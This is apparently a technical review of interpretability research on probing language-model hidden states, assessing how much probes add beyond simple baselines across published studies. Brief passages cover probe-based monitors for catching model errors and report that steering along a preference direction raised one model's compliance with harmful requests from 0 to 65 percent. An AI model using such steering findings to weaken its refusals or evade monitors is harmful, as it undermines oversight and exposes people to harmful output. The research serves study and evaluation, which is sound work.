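A unique share of 0.15 can be nearly all of what the text could explain beyond the cues, or only a small part of it. In the running example, the hidden states raise R-squared from the cues' 0.40 to 0.55. If readers disagree so much that no prediction from the text could exceed 0.56, the hidden states account for almost all of what was left to explain. If the best possible prediction from the text would reach 0.90, they account for less than a third. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, Garg turns this comparison into a score and applies it to four published claims about what language models represent.

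### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The floor is the highest R-squared that any predictor could reach from the baseline's information. The ceiling is the highest that any predictor could reach from the full input, and the headroom is the difference between them. Garg's normalized score, U, is the fraction of the headroom that a probe recovers:

U = (R²(H) − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe can score below the floor, which makes U negative, but it can't exceed the true ceiling because the model computes its hidden states from the input. The ceiling is often below 1 because the input may not determine the target. For example, two readers can rate the same sentence differently.

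A conditional version uses the joint model instead of the probe alone:

conditional U = (R²(B,H) − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the baseline regression reaches the floor, the conditional U equals the unique R-squared of H divided by the headroom. With a ceiling of 0.90, the running example gives a U of 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 and a conditional U of 0.15/0.50 = 0.30. U is lower by 0.05/0.50 = 0.10, the baseline's unique share divided by the headroom. U can therefore understate what the hidden states add, as a plain difference between scores can.

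Exact floors and ceilings can be calculated only for simulated data. For real data, Garg fits a ridge regression, a neural network and two kinds of boosted trees separately to the baseline and to the full input, then scores the best method for each on new data. In two simulations, these estimates were close to the exact values. If the estimate of the floor or the ceiling is too low, U will be too high.

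### When the data get worse and the model does not

Garg's main experiment uses small transformers trained to do a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. For each study, the transformer receives the reported result and its sampling variance, which is the random error to expect from a study of that size. The true effect also varies from study to study, and the transformer is not told by how much. The best weight for a study depends on both:

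weight = 1 / (sampling variance + hidden variation)

If the true effect is the same in every study, two studies with sampling variances of 0.1 and 1.0 should get weights of 10 and 1. If the true effect varies between studies with a variance of 0.5, the weights should be 1.67 and 0.67, so the noisier study counts for relatively more. A transformer can infer this between-study variance only from how widely the reported results scatter.

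The probe's target is the logarithm of the sum of the weights, and the baseline contains only the sampling variances. If the probe outperforms the baseline, the hidden states therefore contain some information about the hidden variation. Garg probed the transformers on data like their training data and on data with much noisier studies. The table shows the results for the largest transformer, averaged over five training runs. All regressions are linear.

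| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Joint model | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Fraction of the headroom recovered | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The hidden states' conditional gain over the baseline fell by almost half, and the headroom shrank in nearly the same proportion. Noisier studies provide less information about the hidden variation, so even a regression with access to every reported result does much worse.

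The figure of 0.95 depends on the linear ceiling, which is too low. Garg generated the data and could calculate the exact ceilings, which are 0.82 and 0.47. Against these ceilings, the best probes recover 78 percent of the headroom on the original data and 82 percent on the noisier data. Both fractions are below 0.95, but the fraction still does not fall on the noisier data.

Garg concludes that information was lost in the data, not in the representation. This is convincing for what a probe can read from the hidden states, but the transformer's own predictions got worse. On the original data, their error was within 3 percent of the error of an ideal predictor that knows the hidden variation. On the noisier data, it was about twice as large. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the transformer has to estimate the variation, but it may also be making poorer use of what its hidden states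 contain.

### Two ways for headroom to vanish

Suppose a sentence's rating is the sum of a part that the cues capture, with a variance of 1, and an effect of sarcasm:

T = cue part + s × Z

Z is 1 for a sincere sentence and −1 for a sarcastic one. Both kinds are equally common, and sarcasm is unrelated to the cues. The strength of the effect is s, and r is the share of Z's variance that a perfect reader could recover from the text. The rating then has a variance of 1 + s². The cues explain 1 of this and the full text explains 1 + s²r, which gives:

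headroom = s²r / (1 + s²)

| Case | s | r | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm matters and the text reveals it | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sarcasm hardly affects the rating | 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The text hardly reveals sarcasm | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Garg calls the second case weak target sensitivity and the third weak identification, and proves an upper limit on the headroom for each. In both cases, even a language model that made perfect use of the text would raise R-squared by only 0.01 over the cues alone, so we could learn almost nothing about the model from a unique share near zero.

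In the meta-analysis data, the exact floor rose by 0.08 and the exact ceiling fell by 0.36. The drop in the ceiling, caused by weak identification, accounts for about four fifths of the lost headroom.

Floors can also differ between datasets that have the same target. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for how precisely a gene's average activity can be estimated from the cells in a dataset. The baseline was how thoroughly each cell had been sequenced. The floor was an R-squared of 0.60 on one dataset and 0.13 on another. The probe reached 0.81 and 0.57, so it recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57 and 52 percent.

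### Floors without a language model

The baselines for the four published claims use no language model. They use short sequences of characters or words, or summaries of the moves in a game. The language model also received only a sequence of letters, so in principle the floor could be as high as the ceiling. The two differ because a text classifier learns only from the probe's training examples, whereas the language model has already learned about cities, numbers and people from its own training data. Headroom here means what that training and the model's computation can add.

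The probe's training examples can't supply this knowledge, so we can't use them to estimate the ceiling. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for all the language models, which makes positive values of U too low if the true ceiling is lower. A better text classifier would raise the floor and reduce U, so the two errors bias U in opposite directions and its values are only approximate.

### The Othello board

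Garg reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) probed Othello-GPT for whether each square was black, white or empty, with accuracies of 0.88 to 0.98 for nonlinear probes and 0.76 to 0.79 for linear ones. They took this as evidence that the model had built an internal representation of the board from the moves alone. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that linear probes do better when discs are labeled "mine" or "theirs" from the viewpoint of the player about to move, rather than black or white.

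The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. Garg trained new probes on the released model and compared them with the three nested baselines described earlier. The richest baseline leaves out only the flips, so the gap between its score and 1 measures their effect. The table shows U for each combination.

| Baseline | Nonlinear probe, black/white | Linear probe, black/white | Linear probe, mine/theirs |
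|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Also the last few moves | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Also who last played on each square, and when | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board holds with relative labels, and the choice of baseline hardly matters there. With absolute colors, a linear probe recovers nothing beyond what can be predicted from where players placed their discs. Garg's probes had fewer training examples than the original ones, but the original linear scores would not exceed the richest input-only baseline, about 0.80, either.

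The model may still encode the absolute colors despite this failure. A disc's color follows from whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and which color that player has. A linear probe can't compute the color from these two facts, but a nonlinear probe can, which may be why it still recovers 45 percent of the headroom. It is harder to say how much of this recovery is due to Othello-GPT and how much to the probe. A baseline that roughly estimated flips without simulating them would also raise the floor and might lower all three scores in the last row.

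### True and false statements

According to Garg, Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones, even for kinds of statement the probe never saw in training. Garg's text classifiers, trained and tested on the same kind of statement, scored between 0.45 and 0.65 on nine of eleven datasets, where chance is about 0.50. They scored 0.99 and 0.97 on the other two, which contain statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A statement that begins with "ninety" and contains "is larger than" is usually true, so a classifier can do well without comparing the numbers. Probes trained and tested on these two datasets therefore give little evidence about whether the hidden states represent truth.

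Transfer between datasets is a better test. When Garg trained a text classifier on both number datasets and tested it on translations from Spanish to English, its accuracy was 0.49. The published probes for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B reached 0.97. In another test, the training data was statements about which country a city is in, together with their negations, and the test data was negated translations. The text classifier scored 0.50, and the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. Wording can't explain the probes' accuracy, so the text classifier's results don't refute the claim of a transferable direction.

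Two other transfers are less favorable to the original claim. A text classifier trained only on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the numbers that made a statement true now make it false. The probe for Llama-2-13B scored 0.07 on the same test, which suggests it had learned much the same cue. The probe for Llama-2-70B scored 0.55, close to chance. On the transfer from statements about cities to their negations, the text classifier scored 0.35, the 13B probe 0.75, and the 70B probe 0.37.

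In both successful transfers, the training data contained statements and their opposites, so a cue such as "begins with a large number" could not predict the label. A probe trained on only one kind of statement could rely on such a cue. Successful transfer rules out only the wording cues that a classifier can learn from the training statements. A direction that tracks how often people write a claim, for example, might also transfer.

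### Attributes of users

Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation, and concluded that the chatbot forms an internal model of its user. According to Garg, they reported "reading" probes, applied after a prompt asking about the user, and "control" probes, applied at the end of the user's message and used to steer the model.

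| Attribute | Text floor | Reading probe | Control probe | U, reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Every reading probe scores within the 95 percent interval of its floor, and every control probe scores below its floor. The values of U are nearly meaningless here. For age, the headroom is only 0.02, so one more percentage point of accuracy would raise U by 0.5. Garg sensibly relies on the raw accuracies.

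Little of the original evidence that the chatbot models its user still holds, but role-played conversations that reveal the user's attributes can't show that it lacks such a model either. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote these conversations, and some of the cues come from each model's writing style. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

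The text alone can predict an attribute better than chance even when the writer is forbidden to name it. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) imposed this ban in their study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that never contain the word for the character's emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested the effect of such a ban on similar stories from a replication with twelve emotions. The average of a story's static word vectors identified the emotion in 41 to 51 percent of stories, compared with 11 percent for always guessing the most common emotion. A story about grief uses words that often appear near "grief", even without the word itself. Studies that rely on a ban therefore still need to measure how well the text alone predicts the attribute.

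### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, artworks and news events through Llama-2 and trained linear probes on the last token of each name. The probes predicted coordinates and dates so well that Gurnee and Tegmark credited the models with "basic ingredients of a world model". Garg's baseline uses how often each sequence of two to four characters occurs in these names. The table shows the published probe scores. To check that the two analyses were comparable, Garg also reran the New York City probe for Llama-2-7B and got 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

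| Target | Text floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Death year of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
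| Date of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling predicts more than one might expect, partly because some names state the location. About a quarter of the worldwide names originally ended with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Still, the worldwide probes exceed the spelling baseline by 0.27 and 0.30, so the claim clearly holds against it.

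The claim about New York City does not hold up against the text-only floor. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model had its greatest relative advantage there, and suggested that large enough models could form detailed maps of single cities. But the largest model's score of 0.36 lies within the floor's 95 percent interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Names in the city often contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may just be better at using them. The original paper's own results also give reason for doubt, because when the 70B model's probe had to locate places in a borough missing from the probe's training data, its error was 0.43, where guessing scores 0.50.

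Garg did not fit a joint model for these datasets, so it is unknown whether the hidden states predict anything beyond what spelling predicts for New York City.

### Static word vectors on the same places

Unlike character sequences, static word vectors give a probe information about the world from outside its training data, because they summarize which words tend to appear together in a large collection of text. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found that Word2Vec's static vectors often predicted city coordinates with less error than BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and much smaller models, but they did not test static vectors on their own data.

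Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each name to predict coordinates for the worldwide places and year of death for the historical figures. The R-squared was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of vectors. These results are no better than Garg's spelling baselines of 0.61 and 0.60. Spelling and word associations may capture different cues, so a baseline that uses both could be stronger than either alone.

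The objection to the older and smaller models does not apply to Llama-2-7B. Its hidden states beat GloVe, one standard set of static vectors, by 0.28 to 0.41 in R-squared. When Barenholtz added static vectors to the hidden states in a joint model, R-squared rose by at most 0.01. The baseline's unique share is therefore close to zero, so the difference in R-squared between the two is a good estimate of the hidden states' unique share.

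An average of word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These reached an R-squared of 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, compared with 0.77 and 0.81 for the hidden states of Pythia-2.8B and 0.89 and 0.90 for those of Llama-2-7B. The article vectors match Pythia in R-squared, as Barenholtz says, but their median error was about 2,450 kilometers, compared with about 1,190 for Pythia.

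The article vectors are also a generous baseline. Each vector is already matched to the right place, while a language model has to infer the place from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the same source as the places. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and presents the result as proof that word associations can be enough for a high score, not as evidence that language models lack a map.

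### Countries or coordinates?

A probe could predict places' coordinates well even if the model had no map. If the hidden states recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's average coordinates from its training labels. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. The error rose from about 0.07 to about 0.16, still far below the 0.50 for guessing. They considered this weak evidence that the geography was in the model and not only in the probe.

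Barenholtz calculated that predicting the average coordinates of a place's true country gives an R-squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any probe. This baseline leaves at most 0.04 of R-squared to explain. Worldwide R-squared has weak target sensitivity because it hardly depends on where a place lies within its country. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model encodes locations within countries or only which country each place is in.

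A better measure is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average from both. For Llama-2-7B it was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and for GloVe it was about 0.05. Barenholtz calls all of these poor, but in the same paper a newly trained probe reached 0.55 and 0.53 after everything that country could linearly predict was removed from the hidden states. The original probe presumably missed this finer information because errors between countries dominated its training. Removing what the static word vectors could predict as well lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39, so the hidden states contain location information that is finer than country and mostly absent from those vectors.

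That information does not help predict locations on a continent missing from the training data. When Barenholtz left out each continent in turn, every set of predictors did worse than guessing the average. For Llama-2-7B, R-squared was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Leaving out a single country is an easier test, because its neighbors usually remain in the training data.

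## Do probes of preference, confidence and correctness add to simpler predictors?

Three studies from 2026 include their own baselines, whereas Garg had to build them for claims that other researchers had already published. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, probe which tasks a language model prefers. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, looks for signs of errors that the model's output probabilities don't reveal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or refuse. None of them reports a unique R-squared, but their numbers put some limits on it.

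| Subject | Target | Candidate representation | Baseline | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | How strongly the model prefers a task | Hidden state at the end of the task prompt | Text embedding of the task | Separate correlations |
| Confidence | How badly the model predicts the next token | Hidden state, usually from a middle layer | Highest output probability and size of the hidden state | Partial rank correlation |
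| Correctness and refusal | Correct answer, wrong answer or refusal | Hidden state just before the answer | Four classifiers given the question | Separate accuracies |

### Which tasks a model prefers

An early write-up of the preference project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, studied Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The model saw two tasks at a time, such as a math problem and a request for a story, and chose one to complete. After about 15 comparisons per task, a statistical model gave each of 10,000 tasks a utility, μ, so that:

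probability of choosing A over B = Φ(μ of A − μ of B)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. The probe predicts the utilities from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that contains a single task, so it has no access to any choice between tasks.

On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.86. Topic alone might explain this correlation, because Gemma prefers math and fiction and avoids harmful requests. A stricter test left one of 12 topics out of the training data and predicted the utilities of that topic's tasks. The correlation was 0.82 for the instruct model, which makes the choices, and 0.63 for the pre-trained version of Gemma. It was 0.35 for a small sentence-embedding model, which suggests, according to the write-up, that the content of the tasks explains only a minor part of the preferences.

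A reader objected that an embedding model with 22 million parameters was not a fair baseline and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has about 8 billion. The write-up's author agreed, tried it, and replied that it came almost up to the pre-trained model. That would put it a little below 0.63 across topics. Squaring the correlations gives a lower bound on what the hidden states add to each embedding:

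small embedding: 0.82² − 0.35² = 0.55

large embedding: 0.82² − 0.63² = 0.28

Using the large embedding as the baseline halves the lower bound on the probe's unique share to 0.28, which is still substantial. The upper bound is about 0.54. Repeated measurements of the utilities correlated at 0.94, so even a perfect predictor could explain only about 0.94 of their variance, and the embedding already explains about 0.40.

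These limits are rough. The lower bound assumes that a joint model would do at least as well as the probe alone, which may not hold on a new topic. A joint model might use features of the embedding that predict preferences in eleven topics but make its predictions worse in the twelfth. Squared correlations are also unaffected by errors in the scale of the predictions, which are likely when a topic is missing from the training data.

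Even a secure bound would not show what the extra information is. In the discussion of the write-up, its author raised the possibility that instruction training only teaches a model to gather information at the tokens that mark the end of a turn, where the probe reads it. The instruct model's hidden states would then summarize the task better without necessarily recording how much the model likes it.

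Gilg and colleagues used the larger embedding as their baseline and added a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The probes' correlations were 0.867 on new tasks and 0.834 on new topics for Gemma, and 0.943 and 0.872 for Qwen. Both probes beat the embedding, by a wider margin on new topics. The paper charts the embedding's scores without stating them, and it again scores the probes and the embedding separately. If the embedding still scored about 0.63 on new topics, the lower bound on the unique R-squared of Gemma's probe would be about 0.30.

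### Changing the preference but not the task

Gilg and colleagues also tried to change the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and gave the model a response that complied with each request. By default, the probe scored the harmful requests 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play a cruel character who enjoys suffering, the probe scored the harmful requests 1.15 higher. For a probe on the text embedding of the same conversations, the difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative.

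This is better evidence than the correlations that the probe is not a topic detector, because the topic is the same in both conditions. However, the sign changed only in Gemma when the probe used the hidden state at the end of the response. In Gemma at the end of the request, and in Qwen at both positions, the difference shrank toward zero but did not change sign. The embedding was also a strong baseline, since it separated harmful from harmless requests better than the end-of-request hidden states did.

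Some of the paper's other tests are less convincing as controls. In one, Gemma received a ten-sentence biography in which one sentence expressed a like or dislike. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons. According to the paper, a probe that only describes the text would miss a change to one sentence, but a text classifier given both the biography and the task could learn to match them.

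The probe, which was trained on the default utilities, also partly transferred to the cruel character's utilities. Its predictions correlated with them at 0.243, even though the character's utilities correlated with the default ones at −0.146. The correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance. The result may also be sensitive to the set-up, because the early write-up reported −0.16 for the same character with a probe from a different token and a neighboring layer.

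### What output confidence leaves over

Carmichael comes closest to measuring a unique share, because the statistic controls for the baseline. The probe predicts the model's log-loss on each token of a text. The model's confidence is often low when its loss is high, so a probe could predict the loss by detecting confidence, which is already available from the output.

The control for confidence has three steps:

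1. A regression predicts each token's loss from the highest probability in the output and the length of the hidden state vector.
2. A linear probe learns to distinguish tokens whose loss is higher than this prediction from tokens whose loss is lower. Carmichael calls this remaining signal "decision quality".
3. On new tokens, ranks replace the probe's scores, the losses and the two controls. The result is the partial correlation of the scores with the losses, given the controls.

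For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 with the controls. Squaring 0.289 gives a partial R-squared of 0.084, so the unique share must be smaller than 0.084. If the controls explained half of the variance in the ranks, the unique share would be 0.042.

Controlling for output confidence lowered the correlation by an average of 60.3 percent across 14 models, and the paper calls the lost part "output confidence in disguise". That figure is the drop in correlation, not the share of the probe's explained variance that confidence accounts for. The paper's description attributes all the shared variance to the baseline, even though the model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states.

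The highest probability is a thin summary of an output that covers about 50,000 tokens. Stronger controls left less for the probe:

| Control, smallest GPT-2 model | Correlation of probe and loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.514 |
| Highest probability and vector length | 0.289 |
| The same two, plus the entropy of the output | 0.211 |
| The same two, plus a neural network's prediction of the loss from the last layer | 0.140 |

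Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, is the most natural baseline. If the output probabilities reflected everything the hidden states reveal about the next token, the expected loss would equal the entropy, and the hidden states could not predict the average loss any better than entropy does. The remaining 0.211 suggests that the output probabilities do not reflect some of this information, although the control removes only what the ranks predict linearly.

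The result also depends on the model. With the two basic controls, the correlation was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B. For Llama, adding the last-layer prediction reduced it to 0.031. A claim that hidden states add to output confidence therefore needs to be tested on the model it concerns.

### Errors that only the probe catches

Carmichael also tested the probe as an error detector by comparing two monitors. One flags the 20 percent of outputs with the lowest confidence, and the other flags the 20 percent with the worst probe scores. The test covered three instruct models on three question-answering datasets, with probes trained only on Wikipedia text. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, errors flagged only by the probe monitor made up 10.9 to 13.4 percent of all errors.

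That range sounds useful, but random flags would also produce exclusive catches. If confidence catches a fraction c of the errors, random flags on 20 percent of outputs catch this many that it missed:

exclusive catches of a random monitor = 0.20 × (1 − c)

For GPT-2's predictions of ordinary text, Carmichael calculated a random rate of 13.0 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for the probe, so the real gain is 1.9 percentage points. Carmichael gives no random rates for the question-answering datasets and acknowledges that the results do not establish a margin over chance. By the formula, random flags would match the range of 10.9 to 13.4 percent if confidence caught between 33 and 45.5 percent of the errors. When a model gets more than 44 percent of its answers wrong, confidence could catch at most 45.5 percent of the errors, even if every answer it flagged were wrong, so random flags would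 reach at least 10.9 percent.

The comparison also allows the two monitors to flag up to 40 percent of outputs between them, while confidence alone flags 20 percent. At equal flag rates, confidence was right more often than the probe, so someone with time to check more outputs might do better to check the next least confident ones than those the probe flags. To measure what the probe adds, one could rank outputs by a combination of both scores and compare the results with confidence alone at the same total flag rate.

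### Correct answers, wrong answers and refusals

In the study of correctness and refusal, Qwen3-1.7B was asked 784 factual questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the first word of the answer. Of the four baselines, the first used word counts, and the second used surface features such as the question's length and any year it mentions. The third added the subject area to the surface features. The fourth used everything in the third plus a difficulty category, which labels questions as well-known, obscure or about something after the model's training cutoff.

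| Target | Strongest baseline | Probe | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 0.800 | 0.824 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 0.818 | 0.848 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts only | 0.830 | 0.805 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 0.820 | 0.894 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 0.774 | 0.870 | +9.6 |
| Before or after the cutoff | 0.952 | 0.982 | +3.0 |

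For the last target, the baseline with the difficulty category scored 1.000 because "after the cutoff" is both a category and the label, so the paper rightly excluded that baseline. The category, which is a person's judgment of how hard a question is rather than a feature of its wording, also makes the baseline unusually strong for correctness. Without the category, the best baseline reaches 0.779 on all questions, and the probe's lead grows from 2.4 to 4.5 points.

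Each of these accuracies is for one predictor on its own. For refusals, the probe's clear lead means that the hidden states add information beyond the question's text. For correctness, the probe's leads of 3 points or less are within the variation between folds, and choosing the best of 29 layers gives it an advantage of about a point. Without a joint model, these small leads don't show whether the hidden states add anything.

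The contrast between refusal and correctness also depends on the grader. The main labels came from Qwen3-1.7B itself. With labels from a stricter grader that could search the web, the probe's lead over word counts fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness. Word counts are not the strongest baseline for correctness, but the reversal is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that only refusal has a strong internal signal in this model.

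The small lead for correctness doesn't hold for other models either. On balanced samples from two public question sets, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the strongest question-based baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. Most of the lead remained after the researcher removed refusals. The probe for a larger Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, led by only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

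The apparent conflict with Carmichael, who found almost no signal beyond output confidence in Llama 3.2 3B, may come from differences in targets and baselines. The question-based baselines use no information about the model's output, so Llama's lead of more than 20 points could largely reflect confidence that the output probabilities also show. Li and colleagues, who included token probabilities in their baseline, found much smaller gains for a related Llama model.

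Output probabilities would be an even stronger baseline for refusals. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with "As" (for example, "As of my knowledge cutoff"). In samples of 30 questions about events after the cutoff, all of the refusals and 10 percent of the wrong answers began with a typical refusal opener. At those rates, a rule based only on the most likely first word would classify about 94 percent of such cases correctly, compared with 87 percent for the probe. The samples are too small for a precise comparison, but they suggest that the probe detects a decision already visible in the output.

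### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe's unique R-squared cannot depend on whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose adding a probe on layer 20 to the cues raises the R-squared for predicting readers' ratings by 0.15. If we deleted every later layer, or changed those layers so that they ignored the probe's direction, the hidden states at layer 20 would stay the same, and the increase would still be 0.15.

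When the target is the model's own behavior, deleting the later layers would change the target too, but the probe may still use activity that doesn't influence that behavior. For example, an early layer of Gemma might represent a request as harmful. This could make Gemma less likely to choose the task and also change the activations along a direction that no later layer uses. A probe could predict the utilities from that direction alone.

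A unique share of zero does not show that the model ignores the probed information, because the model's choices could depend on information that the probe shares with the baseline.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives an example of two probes with almost equal accuracy whose directions had very different effects on the model's output. Both were versions of a refusal probe that read the last layer's hidden state, one before and one after the model's final normalization, which rescales the vector. Their accuracies were 88.9 and 89.4 percent. But when the researcher added each probe's direction to the hidden states of questions the model had answered wrongly, the first changed the opening word to a refusal opener in 41 percent of test cases and the second did so in 92 percent.

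### What steering adds

Steering tests influence by changing the hidden states and observing what the model does. Gilg and colleagues added the preference probe's direction at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. At layer 23 of Gemma, with a change of 6 percent of the hidden states' average length, the probability of choosing a task was about 0.01 when the direction was subtracted at that task's tokens and about 0.99 when it was added. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

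This is much stronger than the result in the early write-up, where steering shifted choices by about 17 percentage points on pairs Gemma was undecided about. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. The early probe came from layer 31, but later work found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. Prediction is best at layer 32, so choosing the layer with the highest probe score would have missed most of the steering effect.

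Qwen-3.5-122B's probe predicted preferences better than Gemma's, but steering had no comparable effect. The direction may still influence Qwen, since its architecture sends each token through only some of its parts and may respond differently to a change at a single layer. But the evidence for influence comes only from Gemma.

A successful intervention might change which task the model chooses without changing how the model values it, for example by making the task's tokens more prominent. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation of this kind. The same direction also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent, so its effects extend beyond choices between tasks. In the refusal study, a strong push along the direction made 97 percent of wrong answers begin like a refusal, but only 30 percent ended up as refusals. Forcing the first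 word without changing the hidden state gave about the same result, which suggests that the direction controls little beyond that word.

Steering and variance partitioning also have not yet tested the same part of the preference signal. The large text embedding predicts about 40 percent of the variance in Gemma's utilities, and the probe's direction presumably includes much of what the embedding captures. Steering could work entirely through this shared part. To test this, a researcher could train one probe on the utilities predicted from the embedding and another on the residuals, then steer with each probe's direction separately. If only the first changed Gemma's choices, the hidden states would still explain a unique share of the variance, but there would be no evidence that this share affects Gemma's choices.

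## What changes when the target is a hidden state or a brain recording?

In the studies of preference, confidence and correctness, hidden states predicted a single number or label. In the other two designs, the target is the hidden state itself or a brain recording. The subtractions stay the same, but a share of 0.10 now refers to variance in the hidden state or recording instead of variance in the number or label.

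### Rebuilding hidden states from features

Shen and colleagues call their method the Encoding Probe and the usual kind a decoding probe. The Encoding Probe uses ridge regression to predict every number in the hidden state from features of the input. Its score is the unexplained variance, 1 − R². They fit the regression with all feature sets, then fit a baseline with all but one. The omitted set's unique R-squared is the resulting increase in unexplained variance.

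| Feature set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound at that moment, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonetics | The estimated probability of each speech sound |
| Speaker | Which person is reading |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's parse tree, position of the word, number of words |
| Lexicon | A static word vector of 100 numbers |

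Shen and colleagues' main experiments used BERT and three versions of wav2vec2: one trained only on raw audio, one tuned for speech recognition, and one tuned to identify speakers. All four models have 12 layers, with 768-dimensional hidden states. They sampled about 230,000 hidden states from the speech models and 180,000 from BERT, using audiobook recordings and their transcripts. With so many examples and only a few hundred features, overfitting is a minor concern. Shuffling a feature set instead of removing it gave nearly the same results, so the number of predictors doesn't explain them.

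### Where decoding and encoding disagree

In the untuned wav2vec2, the decoding probe identified speakers with 94.5 percent accuracy at layer 12, up from 45.7 percent at layer 6. Its accuracy for speech sounds at layer 12 was only 46.3 percent. Removing the acoustic features still raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did at every layer, including the last, even though the decoding scores suggest that the last layer mostly encodes the speaker.

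Tuning changed this balance. In the version tuned to identify speakers, removing acoustics or phonetics had almost no effect on the unexplained variance from about layer 7 upwards, while removing speaker identity raised it to nearly 1. A decoding probe could still recover speech sounds from these layers better than chance. The speech-recognition version showed the opposite pattern, with speaker identity accounting for very little of the variance in its top layers, even though a probe could still identify speakers from them.

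Shen and colleagues conclude that the top layers of the speaker-tuned model encode almost nothing but speaker identity. But they tuned that model on the same 100 hours of recordings that they used for the probes, so it had learned to separate these speakers. Another speaker-identification model, trained on different recordings, looked much like the untuned one. The conclusion may therefore hold only for speakers the model was tuned on.

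The experiment on syntax compared BERT with the untuned and speech-recognition versions of wav2vec2. In all three models, removing either the lexical or the syntactic features raised the unexplained variance, and removing the lexical features raised it more. According to the paper, this confirms that the models encode syntax beyond what lexical features explain.

That conclusion is stronger than the feature sets support. The syntactic set includes a word's position and the number of words in the utterance, neither of which measures grammar. The static word vectors predict these two features with an R-squared of only 0.012 and 0.009, so the vectors can't substitute for them. A model that encoded only word position would therefore give the syntactic set a unique share of the variance.

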